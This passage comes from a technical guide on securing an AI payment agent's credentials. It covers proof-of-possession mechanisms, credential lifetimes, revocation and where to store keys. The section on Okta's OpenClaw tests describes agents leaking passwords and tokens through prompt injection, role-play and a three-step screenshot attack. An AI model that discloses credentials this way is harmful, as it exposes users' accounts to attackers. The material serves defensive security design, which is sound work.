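An attacker who can use the agent's key only briefly may still be able to make payments long afterwards. Suppose malicious code runs on the agent's server for one minute. The private key is in a separate signing service, so the code can't copy it, but it can request signatures. Because the signer chooses the `iat` time, the code can request 1,440 proofs, one for each minute of the next 24 hours. It sends these to the attacker with the access token, and the attacker uses each proof from another machine when its minute comes.

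Storing used identifiers doesn't stop someone from using proofs made in advance, because each proof is new to the service. The IETF gives the example of a bank employee who makes proofs on a bank computer and later uses them on another machine, outside the bank's audit controls. In such cases, a proof doesn't show that the sender has the key.

The `ath` field limits the attack because it ties each proof to one access token. If the token expires after an hour, at most about 60 of the 1,440 proofs are usable. The attacker could also prepare proofs for the login server and use a stolen refresh token to get a new access token. However, the attacker couldn't have prepared payment proofs for the new token, since nobody can compute its hash before the token exists.

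The service can shorten the attack further by issuing challenges. If the payments service changes its challenge every five minutes and accepts only the current one, each prepared proof stops working within five minutes of being signed, because the malicious code can obtain the current challenge but can't predict the next. Where services don't use challenges, the IETF advises issuers to keep DPoP-bound access tokens short-lived.

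Mutual TLS doesn't have this problem, because each new connection requires a signature over a fresh random value from the service.

### The Workload Proof Token

Campbell and Schwenkschuster (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Proof Token*, adapt the idea behind DPoP to programs that have a WIT. Their document is an IETF draft, and its August 2026 version made several changes. A Workload Proof Token, or WPT, for the payment might look like this:

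```
{ "typ": "wpt+jwt",
  "alg": "Ed25519" }

{ "aud": "https://payments.example.com/payments",
  "exp": 1796461260,
  "jti": "__bwc4ESC3acc2LTC1-_x",
  "wth": "X9wiPgq3jlSGzAegHCGhNO1lJgUbDoI1Mjkat5QHJB0" }
```

The WIT already contains the public key, so the WPT doesn't need to. Its `wth` field is a hash of the WIT, and its `aud` field names the recipient, normally by its address without the query. The agent sends the WIT in its own header and the WPT in the `Authorization` header. The payments service validates the WIT first, then uses the key in it to verify the WPT. It also checks the algorithm, the recipient, the expiry time and the hash, and should reject a WPT whose identifier it has already seen.

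A WPT covers even less of the request than a DPoP proof, because it has no field for the HTTP method. A dishonest gateway could change a GET request that reads the details of a payment into a DELETE request that might cancel the payment. Companies can add fields to the proof, but services ignore fields they don't understand.

The draft doesn't define a challenge from the service, so an attacker with brief access to the key can make proofs in advance here too. The service should reject a proof whose expiry time is unreasonably far in the future, but a proof made in the morning with an expiry time of 15:01 would still pass this check at 15:00. The `wth` field makes such proofs useless once the WIT expires, typically within hours.

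Before August 2026, the WPT had a separate header, which Kasselman and colleagues still describe in their July draft. It now goes in the `Authorization` header. An HTTP request can have only one such header, so an agent that sends a WPT can't put a bearer token there as well. Campbell and Schwenkschuster intend this, because a service that accepted both in one request might rely on the bearer token, and a thief with a copy of that token could then get in without the key. A company moving from bearer tokens to WPTs therefore has to choose one for each request.

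Other headers can still carry tokens that describe the user or the transaction. For example, the invoice agent might forward a token showing that a clerk approved the bill. The WPT then has to include a hash of that token, so a gateway can't replace the token with one showing the finance director's approval. If the WPT doesn't include the hash of such a token, the service must not use that token to decide what the agent may do.

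A WPT isn't tied to HTTP, so programs can also attach one to a message in a queue. However, the longer a message waits, the longer the proof has to remain valid and the more time a thief has to replay it. Campbell and Schwenkschuster forbid software from writing complete proofs to logs by default, because a thief could replay an unexpired proof found in a log.

### Signing the body

The signature in a DPoP proof does not cover the request's body, query or most of its headers. Programs that relay an HTTP message may write it differently, for example by reordering or combining headers, and a signature over the whole message would then fail unless both ends first converted the message to a common form. The IETF chose to sign only enough to prove possession and to rely on TLS to protect the rest. A compromised gateway can therefore change `"amount": 1200` to `"amount": 12000` without invalidating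 the token or the proof.

HTTP Message Signatures, also known as RFC 9421, solve the formatting problem with fixed rules for turning selected parts of a message into text. Salowey and Sheffer (2026), in *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures*, specify which parts a program with a WIT has to sign. Their IETF draft is also still in development, and its latest version dates from 20 October 2026. For the payment, the agent would sign text like this:

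```
"@method": POST
"@path": /payments
"@query": ?priority=normal
"workload-identity-token": (the agent's WIT)
"content-type": application/json
"content-digest": sha-256=:(hash of the body):
"@signature-params": (list of the parts above);
    created=1796461200;expires=1796461500;
    nonce="(random value)";
    tag="wimse-workload-to-workload";
    wimse-aud="https://payments.example.com/payments"
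```

The last entry is a single line, broken here to fit the page. The agent sends the signature in one header and the list of signed parts, with the other settings, in a second. The payments service proceeds as follows:

1. It validates the WIT and takes the public key and algorithm from it.
2. It finds the signature with the right `tag`, rebuilds the text from the request and verifies the signature.
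3. It hashes the body and compares the result with the signed hash.
4. It checks the times, and compares `wimse-aud` with the names in its own settings.
5. It should reject the request if it has already seen the random value.

If the gateway changes the amount, the body no longer matches the hash. If the gateway also replaces the hash, the signature check fails. A thief who captures the request can at most send the same payment again. With DPoP, the thief could put any payment in the body.

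In this protocol, the agent chooses the `nonce` itself, so the value serves the same purpose as `jti` in DPoP and is not a challenge. An attacker with brief access to the key can therefore sign payments in advance and use them later. As with the WPT, these payments work only until the WIT expires, because the signature covers the WIT.

The draft leaves out the host name because gateways often rewrite it, and names the recipient in `wimse-aud` instead. The service compares this value character by character, so it rejects a request if the value has an extra slash at the end, unless its settings also include that version.

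The agent can also require a signed reply by adding the setting `wimse-sign-response` to its request. Without a signature, a dishonest gateway could discard a payment request and return a false success message, and the agent would record the bill as paid. The service uses its own key to sign the status, a hash of the reply, and the random value from the request. The random value prevents a gateway from reusing the reply to an earlier payment. The agent must reject an unsigned reply if it asked for a signature. If it didn't ask, a gateway can remove a signature without the agent noticing.

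Signed replies don't suit every service. A service that streams its output can't hash the whole reply before it sends the first part, and very large replies can be impractical to sign. If the agent requires a signature that the service can't provide, the service has to return an error.

The IETF also permits developers to add a hash of the request body to a DPoP proof, but the agent and the service would have to agree on how to do it. Salowey and Sheffer argue that extending a DPoP-like proof to cover more parts of a request would come close to reinventing Message Signatures.

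| Mechanism | What the agent signs | Where the proof travels | What the service checks it against | What a dishonest gateway could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | The messages that set up the connection | In the connection set-up | The certificate and the hash in the token | Change anything after decrypting it |
| DPoP | Method, address without query, time, identifier, token hash, any challenge | `DPoP` header | The request, the token and the key thumbprint in it | Change the body, query and other headers |
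| WPT | Recipient, expiry time, identifier, WIT hash, hashes of user or transaction tokens | `Authorization` header | The request, the WIT and the key in it | Change the method, body, query and other headers |
| HTTP Message Signatures, in the WIT version | Method, path, query, body hash, WIT, recipient, times, identifier | `Signature` and `Signature-Input` headers | The whole body, the signed parts and the key in the WIT | Change unsigned headers, or repeat or discard the request |

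### What the proofs cost

Mutual TLS needs one signature from the agent per connection, while the other mechanisms need one per request. An agent that sends 500 requests over one connection signs once with mutual TLS and 500 times with DPoP. The difference hardly matters if the key is in the agent's own memory, because a modern processor can make thousands of signatures a second. But if a signing service on the network takes 20 milliseconds per signature, 500 signatures made one after another add ten seconds. The payments service also has to verify each signature.

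Short acceptance periods require accurate clocks. If the agent's clock is two minutes slow, a service with a 60-second limit rejects every DPoP proof as too old. A longer limit solves this but gives thieves more time to use a stolen proof, so a challenge containing the service's own time is better. WPTs and HTTP Message Signatures have no such option in the current drafts. With mutual TLS, the clock's time only has to fall within the certificate's validity period, which is usually hours or more.

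Gateways cause one problem for mutual TLS and another for DPoP proofs and WPTs. With mutual TLS, the company has to trust the gateway to report the agent's certificate correctly. DPoP proofs and WPTs pass through unchanged, but if the gateway rewrites addresses, the service has to check the signed address against its own settings, not against the request. Campbell and Schwenkschuster warn that a thief could otherwise forge the `Host` header to make a proof for another service look valid.

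An HTTP Message Signature remains valid if the host name changes, but not if the path, query or body changes. A gateway that has to rewrite any of the last three could check the agent's signature and add its own, but the service would then authenticate the gateway instead of the agent.

A proof inside the request is not tied to the TLS connection that carries it, so a thief can replay it over another connection. Campbell and colleagues allow companies to link the proof to the connection but leave the method to other documents. A company can also combine mutual TLS between the agent and the gateway with a signed request that goes all the way to the service.

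### Goals for a formal analysis

Researchers analyse a protocol formally by describing it mathematically, specifying what an attacker can do, and trying to prove that the attacker can't break certain properties. Salowey and Sheffer have listed security goals for their protocol to support such an analysis later. They assume that the issuer is honest, that programs receive their WITs securely, and that TLS protects all traffic but may end at gateways, which can then read the traffic.

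Under these assumptions, the service should be able to identify the sender and detect any change to the signed parts of a request. Someone who steals a WIT without its key should not be able to use it. The goals do not include preventing replay, because servers may not share a store of used identifiers. They also do not include ensuring that the agent notices when a gateway discards a request, unless the agent requires a signed reply.

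The IETF also warns that DPoP is no longer secure if an attacker can run code inside the program that uses the key, even when the attacker can't copy the key.

### Choosing a mechanism

The choice depends mostly on which credentials the agent already has and whether the company trusts the gateways between the agent and the service.

| Mechanism | Good fit | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | The agent connects directly to the service, or the company trusts every gateway, and it already issues certificates | Another company's gateway ends the connection |
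| DPoP | The service accepts OAuth tokens, and client certificates are impractical | A gateway must not be able to change the body |
| WPT | Programs have WITs and trust the gateways between them, or exchange messages without HTTP | The method or body needs protection, or the service needs a bearer token in the same `Authorization` header |
| HTTP Message Signatures | Payments and other sensitive requests pass through gateways, or the agent needs signed replies | Gateways rewrite paths or bodies, or the agent needs signatures on streamed replies |

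## Why are credential lifetimes capped, and how short should they be?

Issuers cap lifetimes so that a stolen credential stops working even if nobody notices the theft. They could instead cancel the credential before it expires, which is called revocation, but revocation often comes late and many services never check for it. An hour is a reasonable lifetime for the invoice agent's credential. If the lifetime were much shorter, a brief failure at the issuer would stop the agent from working. Even a lifetime of a few minutes doesn't stop a thief who acts at once or who can renew the credential.

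### Why revocation is unreliable

Suppose a thief copies the invoice agent's certificate and private key. Revocation stops the thief only if all of the following happen:

1. The company notices the theft and tells the issuer.
2. The issuer marks the certificate as revoked and publishes the change.
3. The payments service looks up the certificate's status before accepting it.

For step 3, the service can download a certificate revocation list, which is a signed list of cancelled certificates. It can also check the status of a single certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

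Web browsers have had trouble with both methods. As Entrust's *Short-lived certificates finally approved* (2023) explains, when a status check failed, browsers accepted the certificate anyway. This kept websites reachable when an authority's server was down, but an attacker who controls the network can make the check fail. In 2012 Adam Langley, then at Google, compared such checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. OCSP requests also reveal which sites a person visits, so many browsers don't send them by default.

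Revocation checks can also return outdated answers. The CA/Browser Forum gives a certificate authority 24 hours to revoke a certificate after a key leak, and another 24 hours to publish an updated list. But a signed list or OCSP reply from before the revocation can remain valid for up to ten days, and an attacker who controls the network can keep supplying it for that long. A six-day certificate would expire before the ten days were up.

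Services usually check a JSON Web Token with only the issuer's public key, which doesn't show whether the issuer has revoked the token. Campbell and colleagues therefore make expiry the main protection for Workload Identity Tokens (WITs). They let companies add a list of blocked serial numbers, but services will accept a revoked token until the updated list reaches them. Shutting down the invoice agent doesn't revoke its credentials, so anyone who still has the private key can use them until they expire.

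Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs in containers, can invalidate a program's token when an operator deletes the program. However, *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that a service detects this only if it sends the token to Kubernetes for review. A service that only verifies the signature will keep accepting the token. The paper's example Kubernetes token lasts 365 days, whereas its example SPIFFE token lasts five minutes.

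A service could check with the issuer on every request that the credential is still valid. If 10,000 agents each made a request every ten seconds, the issuer would have to handle 1,000 checks a second. With one-hour tokens and no live checks, it would handle about six renewals a second. Each check also delays the request, and the service has to decide whether to accept the request when the issuer doesn't respond.

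*Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) proposes that an operation's risk determine both the maximum token lifetime and how services check whether a token has been revoked. For low-risk operations, services would use a revocation list that the issuer updates every 15 minutes. For sensitive operations, they would check on every request and refuse it if they couldn't get an answer. The proposal is an individual draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF.

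### A model of exposure

The exposure window after a theft depends on the credential's lifetime and on revocation. As a simple model, suppose a thief steals a bearer token, or both a key-bound token and its private key, at a random moment during the token's lifetime L. The time left is equally likely to be anything from zero to L, so the thief has L/2 on average.

Now suppose revocation takes effect at a time T after the theft, where T is no longer than L. There are two cases:

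- The credential has less than T left, which has a probability of T/L. It expires before the revocation, after T/2 on average.
- The credential has at least T left, which has a probability of 1 − T/L. The revocation ends the exposure after exactly T.

The mean exposure is therefore:

```
(T/L) × (T/2) + (1 − T/L) × T = T − T²/(2L)
```

A 24-hour credential that the issuer revokes four hours after it is stolen has a mean exposure of 4 − 16/48 = 3.67 hours. A one-hour credential without revocation has a mean exposure of half an hour. Without revocation, a credential would have to last 7 hours and 20 minutes to have the same mean exposure as the 24-hour one, but a thief could use it for up to 7 hours and 20 minutes instead of four hours.

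Four hours is optimistic, because T includes the time it takes to notice the theft. In the Drift theft, 12 days passed between the first known exports and the revocation of the tokens. If T is longer than L, revocation makes no difference because the credential has already expired.

Short lifetimes help most against slow thieves. Suppose the invoice agent's token ends up in a log file, and a thief finds it half an hour later. If the token was equally likely to be logged at any point in its lifetime of L hours, the chance that it still works is 1 − 0.5/L. This is 98% for a 24-hour token and 50% for a one-hour token. A five-minute token will always have expired by then.

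In the simple model, the agent uses each credential until it expires. In practice, agents usually replace a credential earlier, often halfway through its lifetime. A thief who copies a credential that is replaced at the halfway point can use it for between L/2 and L, or three quarters of L on average. Services also often accept a credential for a short time after it expires, in case their clocks are fast. If the payments service allows one extra minute, the mean exposure of a five-minute token in the simple model rises from 2.5 to 3.5 minutes.

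### What frequent renewal costs

SPIRE is open-source software that issues SPIFFE credentials to programs. It runs a helper program on each machine, which by default renews a certificate when half its lifetime has passed, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*. If N agents renew at this point, the issuer receives N requests every L/2 seconds, or 2N/L a second. For 10,000 agents the figures are:

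| Lifetime | Mean exposure, if used until expiry | Mean exposure, if renewed halfway | Renewals per second | Issuer outage before the first agents stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours | 0.23 | 12 hours |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 5.6 | 30 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 3.75 minutes | 67 | 2.5 minutes |

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists a default limit of 500 signing requests a second from a single network address, so even 67 requests a second is manageable. Bursts are harder to handle, because if 10,000 agents behind one address start at the same moment, the server needs at least 20 seconds to serve them all. New machines take longer because the server accepts only one registration attempt a second from each address, so registering 1,000 machines that share an address takes almost 17 minutes.

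Issuer outages are a more serious problem, because a lifetime short enough to stop a thief quickly also leaves little time for repairs. When the issuer fails, agents that were about to renew have half a lifetime left before they stop working, and those that just renewed have a full one. With five-minute credentials, the company has two and a half minutes to repair the issuer before the first invoice agents stop paying bills.

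To survive longer outages, a company can set how much of a certificate's lifetime remains when SPIRE renews it, with a minimum of 24 hours. SPIRE also requires at least 12 hours between issue and renewal, so these certificates must last at least 36 hours. A thief who copies a 36-hour certificate and its key can use them for 30 hours on average. The setting doesn't apply to SPIFFE's JWT bearer tokens.

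Agents may not recover as soon as the issuer does. After each failed attempt to reach the issuer, SPIRE's helper program waits longer before it tries again, up to about four minutes by default. With five-minute credentials, the agents on that machine could stay offline for most of those four minutes after the issuer is back. If the outage is long enough for the issuer's signing keys to change, the helper program may no longer be able to verify the issuer, and by default an operator has to restore the connection by hand.

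Short lifetimes also require accurate clocks. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026), a set-up guide for SPIRE, tells operators to correct the clock before doing anything else. With one-hour certificates, a server whose clock is a day off issues certificates that every other machine rejects. A five-minute token allows much less error. If the payments service's clock is six minutes fast, it rejects every new token as expired, and if it is six minutes slow, it may accept stolen tokens for six minutes after they expire.

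The agent also needs a way to receive new credentials while it is running. Schwenkschuster and colleagues note that environment variables, a common way to pass settings to a program, don't change after it starts. An agent that receives its token this way has to restart whenever the token expires, so operators tend to choose a long lifetime. A file or a local service can supply new credentials without a restart.

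The company should choose a credential lifetime at least twice as long as the longest issuer outage it wants its agents to survive. One-hour credentials are enough if the company can reliably restore the issuer within 30 minutes. If outages can last two hours, it needs four-hour credentials, or a second issuing server so that one failure doesn't stop renewals.

### Limits in force and limits proposed

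Website certificates have the strictest binding rules, though their lifetimes are long by agent standards. The first version of the CA/Browser Forum's rules allowed a certificate to last 60 months. The maximum has been 200 days since March 2026, and it will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Twenty-five certificate issuers and all four browser makers voted for this schedule, five issuers abstained, and nobody voted against it.

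CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gives reasons for shortening certificate lifetimes. Services enforce expiry dates far more reliably than they check for revocation. A certificate also records what was true when the authority issued it, and this information becomes less reliable over time. For example, a website can change owners while the previous owner still has a valid certificate for it. Revocation doesn't solve this if nobody tells the authority about the new owner.

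The schedule also limits how long an authority can reuse a check that the applicant controls the website. This limit is now 200 days and will be 10 days from March 2029. When a certificate issued today expires, the check behind it can be 400 days old, compared with 57 days under the 2029 rules. Similarly, an agent's one-hour token isn't much use as evidence if the issuer keeps renewing it from a registration that nobody has reviewed for a year.

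The CA/Browser Forum treats certificates of seven days or less as short-lived, and certificate authorities don't have to support revocation for them. Let's Encrypt has offered such certificates to everyone since January 2026. They last 160 hours, eight hours less than the limit. Let's Encrypt explained in the forum thread *Questions regarding "Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025"* that it wanted a margin for errors in date arithmetic, because it had once issued 90-day certificates that lasted one second too long.

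McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, describes revocation as unreliable but says Let's Encrypt has no plans to make the six-day lifetime the default, because many customers haven't fully automated renewal. The default will fall from 90 to 45 days over the next few years. Agents can't use these certificates to identify themselves in mutual TLS, because Let's Encrypt set 8 July 2026 as the end of its support for client authentication (webhosting.today, *Let's Encrypt changes its root certificates on May 13*, 2026).

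No comparable rule exists for agents. Campbell and colleagues require every WIT to expire and recommend a lifetime of hours. The proof that the agent sends with a WIT must also expire, normally within minutes. The proof can expire much sooner than the token because it needs to work only once, while the agent uses the token for many requests.

*X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) recommends much longer lifetimes for some agents. A certificate would last 1 to 24 hours for an agent that does a single task, 7 to 30 days for one that serves a session, and 90 to 365 days for one that runs permanently. But an agent that runs for a year doesn't need a certificate that lasts a year, because it can renew every hour. If the key for a 365-day certificate is stolen at a random time and the certificate isn't revoked, the thief can use it for about six months on average.

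Sharif therefore adds revocation checks and a "kill switch", a web address at which an authorized person can order the agent's platform to stop the agent. The kill switch is useful if the agent itself misbehaves, but it doesn't stop a thief who has copied the certificate and key to another machine, because the platform doesn't control that machine. In that case, the payments service would still have to check whether the certificate has been revoked.

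At the other extreme, *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026) proposes a default lifetime of five minutes. The article appeared on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and recommends Artis's own design. In that design, each agent gets a key-bound token for one task and can renew it if the task takes longer.

| Credential | Lifetime | Status |
|---|---|---|
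| Website certificate | At most 200 days now, 100 from March 2027, 47 from March 2029 | Binding rule for public certificate authorities |
| Let's Encrypt short-lived certificate | 160 hours | Customer's choice |
| WIT | Hours | Expiry required, length recommended, in an IETF working group's draft |
| Proof sent with a WIT | Minutes | Expiry required, length recommended, in the same draft |
| SPIRE certificate for a program | 1 hour | Default that operators can change |
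| SPIRE JWT bearer token | 5 minutes | Default that operators can change |
| SPIRE signing key | 24 hours | Default that operators can change |
| Agent certificate, Sharif | 1 to 24 hours, 7 to 30 days, or 90 to 365 days | Advice in an individual draft |
| Agent token, Artis | 5 minutes | Default in a proposed design |

SPIRE's defaults sensibly give the bearer token a much shorter lifetime than the key-bound certificate.

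### Testing the figure of 21,666 agent-hours

Artis supports short lifetimes with a calculation. A company has 100 agents working at once, each task takes two minutes, and each agent holds a 15-minute token. Artis calculates that, with 1,000 cycles a day, tokens remain valid for a total of 21,666 agent-hours a day after the work has finished.

The multiplication is right, but it uses more tasks than 100 agents can finish in a day. Each token outlasts its task by 13 minutes, and 100 × 1,000 × 13 minutes is 1.3 million minutes, or about 21,667 hours. However, 1,000 two-minute cycles take 2,000 minutes, and a day has only 1,440. Each agent can finish at most 720 tasks a day, so the largest possible total is 100 × 720 × 13 minutes, or 15,600 agent-hours.

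Even this total assumes that each agent requests a new token for every task. Programs that use OAuth usually keep a token until it is about to expire. If each agent used one token for seven tasks in a row, the token would outlast the work by only one minute, and the total would fall to about 171 agent-hours a day. But the token would need permission for all seven tasks, so a thief could do more with it.

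The total is also a poor measure of the damage from a single theft, since a thief who steals one of these tokens can use it for at most 15 minutes. It is a better measure of how many tokens there are to steal. At 15,600 agent-hours a day, about 650 leftover tokens would be valid at any moment, in addition to the 100 in use.

Artis writes that credentials that expire when the task ends would reduce the total to almost zero. But the issuer has to write the expiry time into the token before the task begins, when its length is unknown. With the five-minute default, a two-minute task leaves the token valid for three more minutes, which adds up to 3,600 agent-hours a day for 72,000 tasks. The issuer could revoke each token when its task ends, which in this design takes effect within 30 seconds. That would leave at most 600 agent-hours a day, but only if every service checks for revocation.

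### Thieves who can renew

A short lifetime achieves little if a thief can renew the credential. If the issuer gives a new token to anyone who signs the request with the agent's current key, a thief who has copied that key can renew every hour, just as the agent does. L in the exposure model is then the whole period during which renewal is possible, rather than the lifetime of one token.

A renewal cap limits this period. Artis's design includes one and also prevents an agent from gaining permissions when it renews. With five-minute tokens and at most 11 renewals, for example, access ends within an hour. The agent then has to apply again with new evidence of its identity, which the thief may not have. The cap has to allow for the longest job, so an agent that takes three hours to process the month's invoices needs at least 35 renewals.

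Changing the key at each renewal, which Campbell and colleagues recommend for keys without strong protection, can also lock the thief out. They forbid using a key after its credential has expired. For the invoice agent, this works as follows:

1. A thief copies the agent's token and private key at 09:10. The token expires at 10:00.
2. At 09:30 the agent generates a new key pair and gets a new token for it.
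3. The thief can use the old token and key until 10:00, but they don't work with the new token.

This fails if the agent needs only the old key to get a new token, because the thief can use that key to register a key pair too. The issuer should also require evidence that the thief can't copy, such as a check on the agent's environment. It can also limit each token to one renewal. If both the agent and the thief then try to renew the same token, the issuer can detect the problem from the second request and block both until someone investigates.

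Short lifetimes don't lock out a thief who still controls the agent's machine and can copy or use each new key there. In that case, they only limit how long the thief keeps access after the company cleans the machine.

A thief may also need very little time. The attackers who took TanStack's publishing token released 84 malicious package versions in six minutes. A thief who steals a five-minute token halfway through its lifetime could make 1,500 payments at ten requests a second, and a single large payment might be enough. A limit on the amount, a list of approved payees or approval by a person does more to contain such an attack than a shorter lifetime.

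### When the issuer's signing key leaks

A thief who steals the issuer's signing key can create credentials for every agent the issuer serves. Even if real credentials last only an hour, the thief can keep making new ones for as long as services trust the matching public key or certificate, known as a trust anchor. Campbell and colleagues therefore advise companies to choose the lifetimes of credentials and trust anchors together.

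SPIRE's signing key lasts 24 hours by default, so the simple model gives a mean exposure of 12 hours, compared with half an hour for a program's certificate. Companies can have a longer-lived authority sign SPIRE's own certificate, but that authority's key needs stronger protection because services may trust it for years.

Replacing a signing key in an emergency is faster for some credentials than for others. SPIRL's *Signing Key Rotation* describes how a commercial product for SPIFFE credentials does this. After an operator marks a key as compromised, the product triggers certificate replacement on every machine. Each machine waits for a random time of up to 60 seconds to spread out the requests, so 10,000 machines would average 167 renewals a second over that minute. The whole replacement usually takes minutes.

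The product can't replace bearer tokens in the same way because it has no connection for sending new ones to the programs that hold them. The old tokens stay valid for their full lifetime, 24 hours by default. If services stopped trusting the old key immediately, honest agents would lose access until they requested new tokens. If tokens lasted five minutes, the company could wait for the old ones to expire with little delay.

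### Replacing an algorithm

Short lifetimes also make it easier to replace a cryptographic algorithm that has become weak, which is one of the reasons the CA/Browser Forum gave for its schedule. The need became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced in *Joint statement from OpenAI and Anthropic on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers were testing unreleased AI models when they found the weaknesses.

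The companies did not name any algorithm and said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the US National Security Agency had called the discoveries a "significant threat" earlier that week. The findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

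Today's agent credentials mostly use RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, such as ES256 and Ed25519, which are not among the post-quantum standards. The statement doesn't reveal whether any of them are affected, but a company may want to be able to replace them quickly. It would have to do the following:

1. Update the payments service and other relying parties so that they accept the new algorithm.
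2. Give them a new trust anchor that uses it.
3. Have the issuer sign all new credentials with the new algorithm, and have agents generate new keys for it.
4. Wait until the last old credential has expired.
5. Configure every service to reject the old algorithm and the old trust anchor.

Credential lifetime affects only step 4, which takes an hour with one-hour credentials and up to a year with 365-day certificates. Step 5 is essential because an attacker who can break the issuer's old algorithm can forge credentials with any expiry date. Short lifetimes let the company take step 5 soon without cutting off honest agents that still hold old credentials.

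The other steps can take much longer. In October 2014, the CA/Browser Forum adopted its first ballot to phase out SHA-1, a weak hash function once common in certificate signatures. Its rules still allowed some uses of SHA-1 in certificates and revocation lists until September 2026.

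## Where should an agent's private key be kept?

The invoice agent's private key is best kept in a hardware chip or a separate signing service, where neither the language model nor other programs can copy it. But an intruder who can reach the signing interface may still get signatures without having the key, so the signing service has to check what it signs and for which program.

### The rule about the model

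In their July 2026 draft, Kasselman and colleagues state that the language model must not have access to the agent's credentials, or to any others needed for tools and services. A model that can see a credential might misuse or reveal it. An attacker can cause this through prompt injection, for example by hiding instructions in an invoice. Yaron Sheffer had asked for this rule in a review a month earlier, because the model is the part of an agent most vulnerable to such attacks. Replying to the review on the IETF's mailing list, Bu (2026) suggested putting keys and signing behind a separate component that receives a narrow request and can refuse it.

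Even when the private key is left out of the model's prompt, the model can read it if the agent has a tool that reads files or runs commands and the agent's user account can open the key file. In a safer set-up, the model outputs only a request such as "pay invoice 4711". Ordinary code checks the request against the company's rules, gets it signed and sends it. The model receives the result, but not the token or the proof.

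### Okta's tests of OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent, first released in November 2025, that people often control through a chat app such as Telegram. It can read files, browse the web and, if the user allows it, run commands. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes how the identity company Okta ran OpenClaw with different language models and tried to get secrets out of it.

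The worst result came from dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model that lacks the usual safety training. The testers told the agent to fill in an inquiry form on a fictional pie company's website. The form had a field for an email address, where the agent entered everything in its credential store, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub access token. Nobody had asked for these, and the agent's instructions mentioned only that it had a tool for managing credentials.

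Claude Sonnet 4.5 disclosed less. When the testers told it to act as an IT helpdesk administrator, it fetched a Wi-Fi password from Keychain, Apple's store for passwords and keys, and sent it to the attacker over Telegram. It could fetch the password because the user had earlier clicked "always allow" for some Keychain items.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the testers assumed that an attacker had taken over the user's Telegram account and that the agent had full access to the computer. The attack had three steps:

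1. The attacker asked for an OAuth refresh token, but told the agent not to show it in Telegram because that would be unsafe. The agent praised the caution and displayed the token in a window on the user's screen.
2. The attacker sent a reset command, which erased the conversation, so the model no longer had any record of the token on the screen.
3. The attacker asked for a screenshot of the desktop, and the agent sent it to the chat.

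In another test, the agent sent a Gmail account's refresh token and then warned that the user should revoke it. But the Claude models often refused suspicious requests and became more cautious after repeated attempts. One agent refused to write code that would have exposed credentials in its context.

Kirk and Daly give no success rates, so the tests show that such leaks can happen but not how often. Okta also sells products for controlling agents' access, and Anthropic has since released newer models. Still, the screenshot attack worked because each step looked harmless to a model that couldn't remember the previous one, not because the model was weak.

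All these secrets were passwords or bearer credentials. If the refresh token had been bound to a key in hardware, the screenshot would have been useless on the attacker's own computer. The attacker could still have told the agent to read the user's mail, because binding a token to a key doesn't prevent harmful requests made with valid authority.

### Six places to keep a key

**A file that the agent can read** is the least safe place. The security company Hudson Rock found that malware had copied an OpenClaw user's configuration, including the file `device.json`, which contained the device's private key. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, a data-stealing program first seen in 2018. It collected files with certain extensions and folders with certain names, and had no special routine for OpenClaw. A more cautious model wouldn't have helped, because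 the malware read the disk directly. Campbell and colleagues require operators to keep private keys out of logs, software images and configuration files.

**An operating-system key store**, such as Keychain, encrypts secrets and releases them only to programs that the user has approved. This protects keys from malware that only collects files. However, Trend Micro describes OpenClaw skills (add-ons for the agent) containing malware that shows a fake password prompt and then takes private keys from Keychain. An agent that works at night also needs approval in advance, much like the "always allow" setting in Okta's test.

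**A separate signing service** keeps the key in its own process, ideally under another user account. The agent sends it data and gets back a signature, never the key. Developers have long used such a service for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. IETF's *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol* calls the service an "agent", though it has nothing to do with AI. An intruder with ordinary rights shouldn't be able to copy the key, provided the service stops other programs from reading its memory. An intruder who can request unlimited signatures might also work out the key from tiny differences in how long each one takes, so the service needs signing code that resists this attack.

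**A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) or secure enclave** is hardware that generates the key and never releases it, so even an administrator can't normally copy it. Many Windows computers have a TPM, and Apple's equivalent is the Secure Enclave. Google's *Protecting cookies with device bound session credentials* explains that the company uses both to protect browser logins, because no operating system can reliably stop login cookies from being stolen with software alone.

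**A cloud key service** keeps the key in the provider's systems and signs for the agent over the network. The company can see every signature in a log and disable the key centrally. As with any outside key service, the weak point is the agent's login, especially if the agent stores its login credentials in a file.

**A confidential virtual machine** runs in the cloud with its memory encrypted by the processor, so the provider's software can't read it. A key service can withhold the agent's private key until the machine proves that it started from the expected software image, so an attacker who has altered the image doesn't get the key. But the encryption doesn't protect the key from malicious code that gets into the machine later, for example in a package that the agent installs.

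| Place | Malicious program under the agent's account | Intruder with administrator rights |
|---|---|---|
| File the agent can read | Can copy the key | Can copy the key |
| Operating-system key store | Can copy it with the user's password or a standing approval; otherwise neither | Can often copy it |
| Separate signing service | Can use the key, unless the service refuses | Can copy it from the service's memory |
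| TPM or secure enclave | Can use it | Can use it |
| Cloud key service | Can use it, even from elsewhere if it steals the login | Can use it |
| Confidential virtual machine | Inside the machine, can copy the key if it's in the agent's memory, otherwise use it | On the provider's host, neither; inside the machine, can copy or use it |

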